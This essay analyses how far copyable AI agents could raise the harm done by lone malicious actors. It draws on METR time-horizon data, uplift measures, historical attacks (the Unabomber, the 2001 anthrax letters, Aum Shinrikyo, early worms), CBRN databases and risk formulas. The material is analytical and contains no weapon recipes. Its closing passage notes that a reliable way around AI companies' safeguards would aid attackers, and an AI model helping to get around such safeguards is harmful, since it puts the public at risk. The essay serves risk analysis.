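# Misuse of copyable AI systems by a small number of malicious users

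## What a malicious user can rent: the background

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. It differs from an accident, where nobody intended the harm, and from loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. States, companies and criminal gangs can misuse AI. A separate worry is misuse by lone actors, who plan and carry out harm without belonging to an organisation that directs them, and by small groups that no organisation directs or supports.

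More than a billion people use AI. Suppose one of them wants to hurt many strangers, and has a laptop, some savings, no relevant training and no friends who would help. People with such aims have always existed, but very few have done large-scale harm, partly because they lacked the skills and labour. This person can now use AI systems that answer expert questions in most fields and carry out long stretches of skilled computer work. How much more can they do with that help, and where would their plan still fail for the same reasons as before?

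### Models, copies and agents

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sets the weights through training, which is very expensive for a leading model. Running the model is cheap by comparison, and because the weights are a file, a data centre can run thousands of instances, or copies, at once. Copies share the same abilities and weaknesses, but each works on its own conversation or task unless someone links them.

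An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. A chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. An agent told to find out why a website loads slowly will read the site's code, run a test, look at the result, change something and test again, until the site is faster or the budget runs out. The same model can be used in both products. The surrounding software makes it an agent by giving it tools and feeding each result back to it.

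Most people rent access to an AI model. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the user sends requests over the internet and pays a subscription or a fee that grows with use. Every exchange passes through the company, so it can keep records, run a classifier (a separate program that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers) and close the account. An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing how they use it. Users can also retrain it, and the developer cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. A malicious user therefore has to choose between the privacy of a private machine and the convenience of renting, because running hundreds of copies of a large model takes equipment that few individuals own.

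### Four properties

Four things about these systems matter for misuse, and all four show up in perfectly innocent work.

One thing a malicious user can rent is knowledge across many fields. Somebody restoring an old farmhouse can ask the same system about lime mortar, planning law and the faded German inscription over the door, and get usable answers on each. Few masons or lawyers could answer all three. The knowledge is patchy, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit's running record of its tests on AI agents, describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with people's, meaning that a system can be strong in one area and weak in another where a person would be good at both.

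Agents also work without rest. Long training runs, for example, need checking around the clock because faults can develop at any hour. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now succeed at 79% of such checks, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had early access, reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model kept a single thread of work coherent over billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

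Users can also run many copies of an AI system at once. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers often run several coding agents at the same time, for a total of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, so an agent that runs for four hours and achieves nothing still adds half a day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, therefore overstated the agents' output in describing this as three days' work for each day of a researcher's. Similarly, a large number of copies doesn't show how much work they do, and this includes the millions that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects a single data centre to run (*The Adolescence of Technology*).

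The last property is low price. Latent.Space put the cost of GPT-6 Astra as a working AI engineer at under $6 an hour. At $6, $1,200 would pay for 25 agents for an eight-hour day. Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the $6 rate, that would pay for about 160 agents round the clock, and a month of it would cost $690,000. At present prices, then, almost anyone can afford a small team of agents, but not a large number of them over a long period.

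### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task. The longer the human time t, the lower the agent's chance of success p, and METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

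p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

Here a and b are the values that best fit the agent's record. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which occurs when b·log t = a. The same curve gives a shorter horizon for 80% reliability.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model at the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the figure would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's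 Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. That pace amounts to a tenfold rise each year.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so the figure does not mean that an agent runs for a week. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The comparison is with a person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, not someone who has worked on it for years.

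METR also distinguishes long tasks from large batches of short ones. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Renting more copies therefore lets a user solve more short problems, but does not by itself lengthen the time horizon.

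Setting many copies on the same problem does not always help. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try helps much only with that last group. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so their tries are not independent. If they were, and each had a 2% chance of success, at least one of a hundred tries would succeed 87% of the time.

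The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates.

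The larger doubt is about work outside the test. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, far fewer than a horizon of a working week would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes and nine minutes, and the extrapolated ones were 33 and 41 times as long. Models do even worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

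I would not expect the benchmark figure to carry over evenly to harmful projects either.

An attacker who tries to break into a computer system learns at once whether it worked. This is much like METR's tests, which include cybersecurity tasks. The recorded cases of one person producing a team's output also come from computer break-ins. A plot that depends on materials, places and other people gives slow and unclear feedback, so the shorter real-world horizons are probably a better guide for it.

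### Attempts, successes and severity

Risk analysts often break a danger of this kind into three factors. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the standard version for catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people try to cause a given kind of harm. The success rate is the share of attempts that cause the intended harm, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt does. With ten attempts a year, a 10% success rate and 20 units of harm per success, the expected harm is 20 units a year. Doubling both rates raises it to 80.

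The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose AI draws in 90 more people a year, all novices (people without training in the field), and only one in a hundred of them succeeds. The overall success rate drops from 10% to 1.9%, but expected harm nearly doubles, from 20 units to 38. Repeated clumsy failures are therefore weak evidence that the danger is shrinking.

The four properties affect these factors differently. Expert knowledge could raise the success rate of people who would have tried anyway, and could raise the attempt rate if some who had given up now think they have a chance. Tireless work mostly affects success, since people often abandon long projects out of boredom or exhaustion. Copies let one person attack many targets, each of which counts as an attempt, and severity may also rise if the attacks hit at the same time. A low price lets more people afford to try.

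Severity is the hardest of the three factors to raise through advice and computer work alone. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning will raise both attempt and success rates, but only a "realistic possibility" that it will raise severity, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. On the British intelligence scale they use, those phrases mean roughly 55–75% and 40–50%. The percentages express confidence that a factor will rise, not the size of the rise. They hold only if the people concerned get access to capable enough systems, for instance through open-weight releases.

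### Uplift, and what counts as distinctive

A malicious person who succeeds with an AI system might have succeeded without it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources already open to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of person with AI / performance of person without AI

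The person without AI still gets a search engine, public documents and ordinary software. If a novice scores 5 points on a test task with no help, 10 with a search engine and 30 with an AI system, the uplift is 30 divided by 10, or 3. Without the search engine in the comparison, it would be 6. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a trial of the AI system alone, to see whether the person contributed anything or only passed on its output.

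When the person could not do the task at all before, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that someone harmless has become a threat. For finite ratios, they give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. But the ratio alone can mislead. A rise from one success in 1,000 to five in 1,000 is a fivefold uplift, yet the person still fails nearly every time. A rise from 40% to 80% is only twofold but adds far more successes.

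A property of AI systems makes them a distinctive danger if it brings a change in kind or in size that search engines, hired help or earlier software did not bring. Much of what agents do is not distinctive in this sense. Mailing programs could send one letter to a million addresses decades ago, so the number of messages is not new. The new ability is writing a different letter to each person and dealing with the replies.

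The baseline that Vaccaro and colleagues use leaves out hired help, which is harder for an AI system to beat than a search engine. People with money could always pay a programmer or a chemist, though an agent at $6 an hour is far cheaper than either. The programmer might also ask what the work was for, refuse it, or go to the police. A company that rents out a model can do some of this through its classifiers and staff. With an open-weight model on a private machine, no other person is involved, and that may be a more fundamental change than the lower price.

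## What individuals and small groups could do before AI agents

Judging how much AI adds requires knowing how much harm lone actors and small groups did without it. Governments have taken them seriously for decades. According to CNA (2025), a US research organisation, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security assessed in 2022 that lone actors were the most lethal of America's domestic violent extremists. CNA adds that one person is harder to catch than a group because they leave a smaller footprint. But the ranking only compares lone actors with other American extremists, and none of them has come close to killing thousands of people.

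Being alone is also a matter of degree. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025) scores each attacker's ties to groups on a scale instead of sorting people into lone and group actors. Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs from a cabin in Montana, was at the solitary extreme. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the American anthrax attacks of 2001, acted alone but worked in a government laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was far too big to count as a small group, but because it had more money and trained staff than a small group would have, its results give a rough upper limit on what a small group could do.

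### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, mailed or delivered 16 home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. They killed three people and injured 24, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). He averaged about one bomb a year and one death every five or six years. His first bomb was primitive, and more than seven years passed before one killed anyone.

Ted Kaczynski built every bomb by hand, so his own labour limited how fast he could work. His training in mathematics had not prepared him for this, and he taught himself by experiment. Investigators later found 40,000 handwritten pages of journals in his cabin. Most of his bombs could hurt only the few people nearby. One that he posted in 1979 went off in the hold of an American Airlines flight and, according to investigators, could have destroyed the plane. The pilots landed safely, and a dozen people were treated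 for smoke inhalation. Although he was very able and worked patiently for seventeen years, he did less harm than many single attacks with ordinary weapons.

Kaczynski was much better at hiding. The task force that the FBI led from 1979 grew to more than 150 full-time staff, who examined every recovered fragment and studied the victims' lives in detail but could not identify him. He left almost no forensic traces, had no personal link to his victims because he picked them from library research, and had no accomplice who could have turned him in. The case broke in 1995 because he wanted people to read his writing. He sent the authorities a 35,000-word essay, which two newspapers published. His brother David came forward with old letters, and a comparison of the writing helped investigators get a search warrant.

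### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. In the Justice Department's *Transcript of Amerithrax Investigation Press Conference* (2008), prosecutors set out their case against Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for years at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. They described him as "one of a handful of scientists with the capability" to make the material in the letters, and said he did the work on nights and weekends just before each mailing.

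If investigators were right that Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, he needed weeks where Kaczynski needed years, but only because his career had already given him the skill and the sample, which an outsider with the same intentions would have lacked. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts this as the only successful biological attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period, and notes that the attacker took his sample from the laboratory where he worked.

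The death toll may be a poor measure of the most harm Ivins could have done. Prosecutors suggested that he feared the end of a vaccine programme he worked on, and hoped an attack would show that it was needed. Someone with that motive could achieve his aim with five addressed envelopes and has no reason to kill as many people as possible.

Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, and no court ever tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee of scientists later reviewed the laboratory work behind the case and could not reach a firm conclusion about the source of the anthrax from the science alone. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not just the science. More important for the baseline, the committee also found it hard to say how much time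 or what skills the attacker needed, according to CIDRAP's *NRC* (2011). Its review therefore does not settle whether only a leading expert could have carried out the attack, though people often cite the case as proof of this.

Investigators took seven years to reach Ivins, although only a little over 100 people might have had access to the material, a far smaller pool of suspects than in the Kaczynski case. According to the Justice Department, the investigation involved more than 10,000 interviews on six continents, 80 searches and 25 to 30 full-time investigators. In 2002, investigators searched the home of a different scientist, whom they later ruled out. Rare expertise shortens the list of suspects, but it also helps the expert mislead investigators. According to prosecutors, Ivins gave the FBI a questionable sample from his own stock.

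### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic cult founded in 1984 whose leader taught that killing could be a virtue. At its peak it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing, survivors and victims' families*, and graduates of Japan's best universities were among the leader's closest aides. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995.

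The cult made chemical weapons that killed people. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released it on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour, killing 13. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. Estimates of the injured range from just under 3,800, in Olson's account, to more than 5,800 in the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, which counts everyone who received victims' benefits. Over its whole history the cult, which had a fortune and tens of thousands of followers, killed 27 people, about nine times as many as the three Kaczynski killed with almost no money and no help.

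Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme did worse. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten attempts, all failures, and Olson found no reported injuries from any of them. The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, but most were young and inexperienced, and few were biologists. It tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that a cult that is paranoid, prone to fantasy and sometimes violent is a bad place for sound scientific judgement. Followers who believe their leader is divine are also unlikely to tell him that the work is poor.

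Haste probably limited the casualties in Tokyo as well. The cult had learned that police were about to raid its buildings, and its main chemical plant had been idle since an accident the previous summer.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Rosenau concludes that large-scale biological attacks are much harder than people often claim. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, stresses that repeated failure did not deter the cult and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. On this view, a failed attack is a warning that a better one may follow. A long study by the think tank CNAS (2011), based on interviews with former leaders of the cult, quotes a comparison with Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless and some are loaded.

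The two lessons are compatible, but the second is more troubling in a world where expert help is cheap. Aum was able to keep failing for years because police did not connect it to its earlier crimes. Kaczynski also avoided arrest for years and used the time to improve. For people who begin without the necessary skill, time without arrest seems to have mattered at least as much as money.

A group with smaller aims could be more successful at achieving them. In 1984, followers of the Rajneeshee sect in the United States contaminated food to incapacitate people for a short time. They made 751 people ill, 45 of whom were hospitalized, and nobody died. The sect achieved its aim with far fewer resources than Aum used in trying to kill.

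### One student and 6,000 computers

Software removed one of the limits that held Kaczynski back, because a program can copy itself without further work from its author. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental program that spread by itself between computers. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*. Morris had begun writing it after arriving at Cornell that August, according to *The Morris Worm*, an FBI history of the case, so he needed less than three months of spare time to disrupt a tenth of the internet.

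The harm to each victim was small. The worm destroyed no files, but it slowed machines so badly that some institutions stayed disconnected for as long as a week. Damage estimates ranged from $100,000 to millions of dollars. Morris also lost control of the worm, which spread faster than he had intended. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but few people received the message in time because the worm had clogged the network.

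Defenders could copy software too. Students at Berkeley wrote a fix for the worm within hours, and the Livermore laboratory adapted it for its own systems and advised other institutions. It had disconnected its 825 unclassified computers from the internet early that morning, and only six were infected.

Morris was a gifted programmer with a Harvard degree, and fairly few people knew about the flaw he used. Later attackers needed less expertise. In February 2000, a 15-year-old in Montreal knocked the websites of Yahoo, eBay, CNN and Amazon offline for hours, using tools that other people had written. That May, a computing student in Manila released the ILOVEYOU worm, which reached tens of millions of computers within days. In 2016, three Americans aged about 20 built Mirai, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked household devices. One of them then published the code, and other people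 used it that October to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

Long before AI agents, one young person could reach millions of victims, and could make up for limited skill by downloading a better programmer's work. The old programs could not adapt. Each did the same thing to every machine, so a single repair worked everywhere, and the damage was mostly lost time and money.

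### What the datasets count

A few famous cases are a poor sample, so researchers have tried to count every case. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used two databases to compare how lone actors and small cells pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with how formal terrorist organisations did. The lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent. Lone actors also seemed to fit their ambitions to their abilities, which suggests that many of them knew their limits. Ackerman and Pinson still considered them a threat, mainly because of the disruption they could cause.

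*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) summarizes databases at the University of Maryland and provides the fullest recent figures. The main database lists 593 plots and attacks from 1990 to 2024 that had a known or possible ideological motive. Individuals account for 14.2% of them (about 84), cells of two to nine people for 7.8%, and formal groups for nearly two thirds.

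Of the 593 plots, 284 reached an attack or an attempted one, and 65 of those (23%) are known to have killed anyone with the weapon in question. Known deaths total 546 over 35 years, or about 16 a year worldwide. Only 28 of the 284 involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 used a toxin, not a living pathogen. The number of plots has mostly fallen since about 2000, while the internet made technical information much easier to find.

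Binder concludes that the attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and confined to criminal cases involving insiders, who already had access through their jobs. The case against Ivins fits that description.

A second database in the same collection records 541 people who used or sought such weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 184 acted as individuals, and 136 of those had criminal rather than ideological motives. Twelve individuals carried out plots that killed five or more people each, a total of 203. All twelve had criminal motives of this kind, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

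A count that covers only terrorists leaves out the deadliest lone users of these weapons. People have killed a dozen others without advanced training, though anything more sophisticated may have required it. Binder adds that some of the largest casualty counts in criminal cases, with hundreds of people hurt, were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference.

### Why the average attack is a poor guide

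The 284 attacks killed 546 people, an average of about two deaths per attack. This average is a poor measure of how bad these attacks are because the number of deaths has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most attacks kill very few people and a very small number account for most of the deaths.

Suppose ten attacks kill 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 80 people. The average is 10, yet nine of the ten attacks killed fewer than that. Leaving out the largest attack lowers the average to 2.2, and adding an eleventh that kills 900 raises it to 91, though the typical attack is no different in either case. One person can't shift the average height of a crowd this way because nobody is tall enough. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculate in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that if American heights followed a heavy-tailed pattern with the same average, one person would be as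 tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

They examined terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006. In the 9,101 attacks that killed someone, the average number of deaths was 4.35 and the maximum was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. That one entry accounts for about 7% of all the deaths. Only 6% of the attacks killed 12 people or more. Above that threshold the numbers closely follow a power law, which one can write as

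P(X ≥ x) = (x / 12)^−1.38

where P is the share of these severe attacks that kill at least x people. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about 24 times rarer. There were 547 severe attacks, so the formula predicts about 23 that kill at least 120 people and about one that kills at least 1,200. With a bell-shaped curve around an average of four, an attack that kills 1,200 would be practically impossible.

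Averages are even less useful for unconventional weapons, because there are few cases. The 19 chemical or biological attacks in Clauset and colleagues' data killed or injured an average of 274 people. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, and the other 18 attacks average 11. Clauset and colleagues say the Tokyo figure is too high, but the Japanese government's count of the injured is higher still, and nearly equals the 5,845 that Binder gives for all 284 attacks in the Maryland data. The totals evidently depend a good deal on who counts as injured.

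How surprising was 11 September, given the attacks that came before and after it? By the formula, a severe attack has about one chance in 1,800 of killing 2,749 people or more. The chance of at least one such attack among 547 is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/1,800)^547 ≈ 26%

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) estimates how likely it was that at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 would occur during the period its data cover. Clauset and Woodard took a record of 13,274 deadly attacks, removed 9/11, drew many random samples from the rest and fitted a curve to the severe attacks in each sample. They estimated the probability at between 11% and 35%. Part of that range comes from using three types of curve, because the data could not show which was right. Under all three, an attack that deadly was not extremely unlikely.

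This is relevant to the three factors of attempt rate, success rate and severity. If a new technology increased the number of severe attacks by half and changed nothing else, the 26% would rise to about 37%. More ordinary attempts also make an exceptional attack more likely, even if nobody becomes more skilled.

Clauset and colleagues found the same pattern for firearms, explosives, knives and fire. The most severe attacks happened about as often in the 2000s as in the late 1970s, despite the technical change in between. Attacks in industrialised countries were rarer, but a larger share of them were extremely severe. Better technology might explain this, but so might politics, since eight of these 30 countries suffered 89% of the worst attacks.

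All these figures mix lone actors with organisations. Al-Qaeda, which killed the 2,749 people in New York, had money, training camps and 19 men willing to die. Nobody has enough cases to draw the same curve for individuals. The database Hamm and Spaaij (2014) built for *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* was then the largest on lone attackers, with 98 people.

### How far to trust the record

None of the 84 or so plots by individuals in the Maryland data killed a thousand people. Even if each plot had a 1% chance of doing so, there would still be a 43% chance that none did. The record is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 10%, but almost no evidence on whether the true rate is 1% or zero, a difference that matters greatly for harm on this scale.

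Past frequencies can also mislead when people change their behaviour. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of American presidents. Nobody had assassinated one by 1864, so a forecast based on the record would have been zero for the next 40 years, but assassins killed three by 1901. A forecaster using those 40 years would then have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, when there was one.

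Experts made the second mistake after the Tokyo attack, when they took one spectacular attack as evidence of a trend. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Binder's count of 546 deaths over 35 years shows how far off they were. Reading a trend into the first few AI-assisted cases risks repeating that mistake, though taking the quiet decades as a guarantee would repeat the forecaster's error of 1864.

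Some attempts go unnoticed. When Aum tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained of a bad smell. Olson acknowledges that some of the cult's releases may have hurt people whose illness doctors attributed to other causes. If the cult had broken up that year, its biological attacks might never have entered any database. Unnoticed failures make the recorded success rate too high, and unnoticed successes make it too low. Nobody knows which are more common, but a failed attempt that harms no one is surely easier to miss.

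The opposite problem affects plots that police stopped. They enter the record because somebody made a mistake, so careless plotters are over-represented. Binder's database of people can't include attackers whom nobody has identified, and the most careful are likely to be among them. If Kaczynski had never sent his essay, his bombings might have remained unsolved, leaving no entry for his education or his years of practice. The bias is probably worse for lone actors than for groups, because lone actors are harder to catch. It also varies by country. More than a third of the people in Binder's database operated in the United States, which he attributes mostly to open courts and detailed press reports.

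The largest gap in the evidence is why people gave up. Binder identifies 32 plots with unconventional weapons that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. Better technical help might have kept some of them working on unconventional weapons. Others may have switched anyway because bombs and guns were quicker. The data are too incomplete to tell these cases apart, because the education of 393 of the 541 people is unknown and there are similar gaps for their practical experience.

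## Why ability and motive rarely met, and whether AI brings them together

Few people have had both the wish to kill large numbers of strangers and the ability to do it alone. Kaczynski had the wish and spent years acquiring a modest ability. Ivins, if prosecutors were right, already had the ability through his job, and Aum Shinrikyo tried to recruit people who had it. Many others have presumably had only the wish, and the main argument for expecting more harm from AI is that it could give them the ability.

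### How the argument developed

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this argument in a *Wired* cover story in April 2000. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarised it as a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy argued that nuclear bombs had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large operations, but that the new technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", in a passage that Amodei quotes at length. Joy proposed giving up whole areas of technology, which Amodei considers too pessimistic.

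Easier weapons are dangerous only if somebody wants to use them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this question of motive in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, anyone could have set one off with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, or glass, but only with extreme policing, and many cities would have been destroyed anyway. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that this was luck, since nobody knew it in advance.

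He calls a situation like the imaginary one a Type-1 vulnerability. In such a situation, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with extreme motives would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, given the limits of today's policing and international cooperation. He calls these people, who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it, the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or the loss of over half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

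Under this definition, the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear bomb in a year, but the bomb was bulky and low-yield. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead produce a disease that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years, because one success would be enough. If anybody could destroy a single city, hundreds of people acting separately could end civilisation, even though none of them could do so alone.

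Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity, so a very large population would contain a sizeable number of such people. Few of them would be trying to end civilisation, though in the case of the cities they could end it without meaning to. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether a technology this dangerous exists or will exist, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the answer is no.

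In a January 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline and the skill. A sufficiently capable AI system could give the loner the specialist's ability without the specialist's reasons not to use it.

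Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with the claim that ability and motive rarely meet. Amodei replies that this is expected if attacks are hard, because only able people succeed at hard things. Suppose a country has one million specialists with advanced degrees, of whom one in a million wants to commit mass murder, and 99 million other people, of whom one in 100,000 does. Then one specialist and 990 others have the motive. If only specialists can succeed, every successful attacker will have an advanced degree, even though specialists are ten times less likely to have the motive. If AI gives everyone else the same ability, the number of people with both ability and motive rises from one to 991.

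The example depends on the harm being hard to do. In Binder's data on criminal cases, people without much education have killed a dozen others with poisons and similar weapons, so the barrier to attacks of that size was already low. Amodei's argument applies to attacks that kill thousands or more, where lack of skill has been a limit. He worries most about biology, and researchers have run trials to try to measure how far AI systems can train a novice in it.

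### The chance of at least one success

Amodei distinguishes seizing power from causing destruction. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the ones to worry about. Where attack is much easier than defence, destruction takes little power, so defenders have to stop every one of many weak actors, and the risk depends on how many there are.

Suppose N people are motivated to carry out some catastrophic attack, and each has the same small chance p of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not succeed is 1 − p. If the N people are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

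P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

All the numbers in this table are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Motivated people (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Average successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | about 1% | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% | about 63% |
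| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 63% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, a catastrophe happens about once a century. In the second, each person is ten times as likely to try and succeed, for example because AI systems give better advice. In the third, the chance per person stays the same, but ten times as many people are involved. Each person still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, but at least one success is now more likely than not.

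The result depends almost entirely on N times p, the average number of successes, and it matters little whether everyone has the same chance. If 100 of the 10,000 people each had a 1 in 100 chance and the other 9,900 had none, the answer would still be about 63%. All of the danger could therefore come from a few capable people.

The chance p is the chance that a person tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If p is one in 10,000, one person in ten might try and one attempt in 1,000 succeed, or one person in 1,000 might try and one attempt in ten succeed. Among 10,000 people, the first case would produce about 1,000 attempts a year, nearly all of them failures that the police would notice, while the second would produce about ten. Laboratory trials of AI systems can help estimate only the success rate. The attempt rate depends on what people want and how they choose to pursue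 it.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, applies the same formula to accidents. Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given decade is 99%. Torres concludes that error could be a greater threat than terror if such technologies spread widely. The result depends strongly on the inputs. If each person's chance were one in 100,000 per decade, the chance that at least one of them pressed the button would be 0.5%.

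### When people are not independent

The formula treats the motivated people as independent of one another, and this assumption affects the result more than any other. Real attackers share tools, read the same news and face the same police. If most of them use a handful of AI models, they also share those models' flaws. Everyone who followed a model's mistaken advice would fail because of it. A reliable way around a company's safeguards would help any attacker who learned of it.

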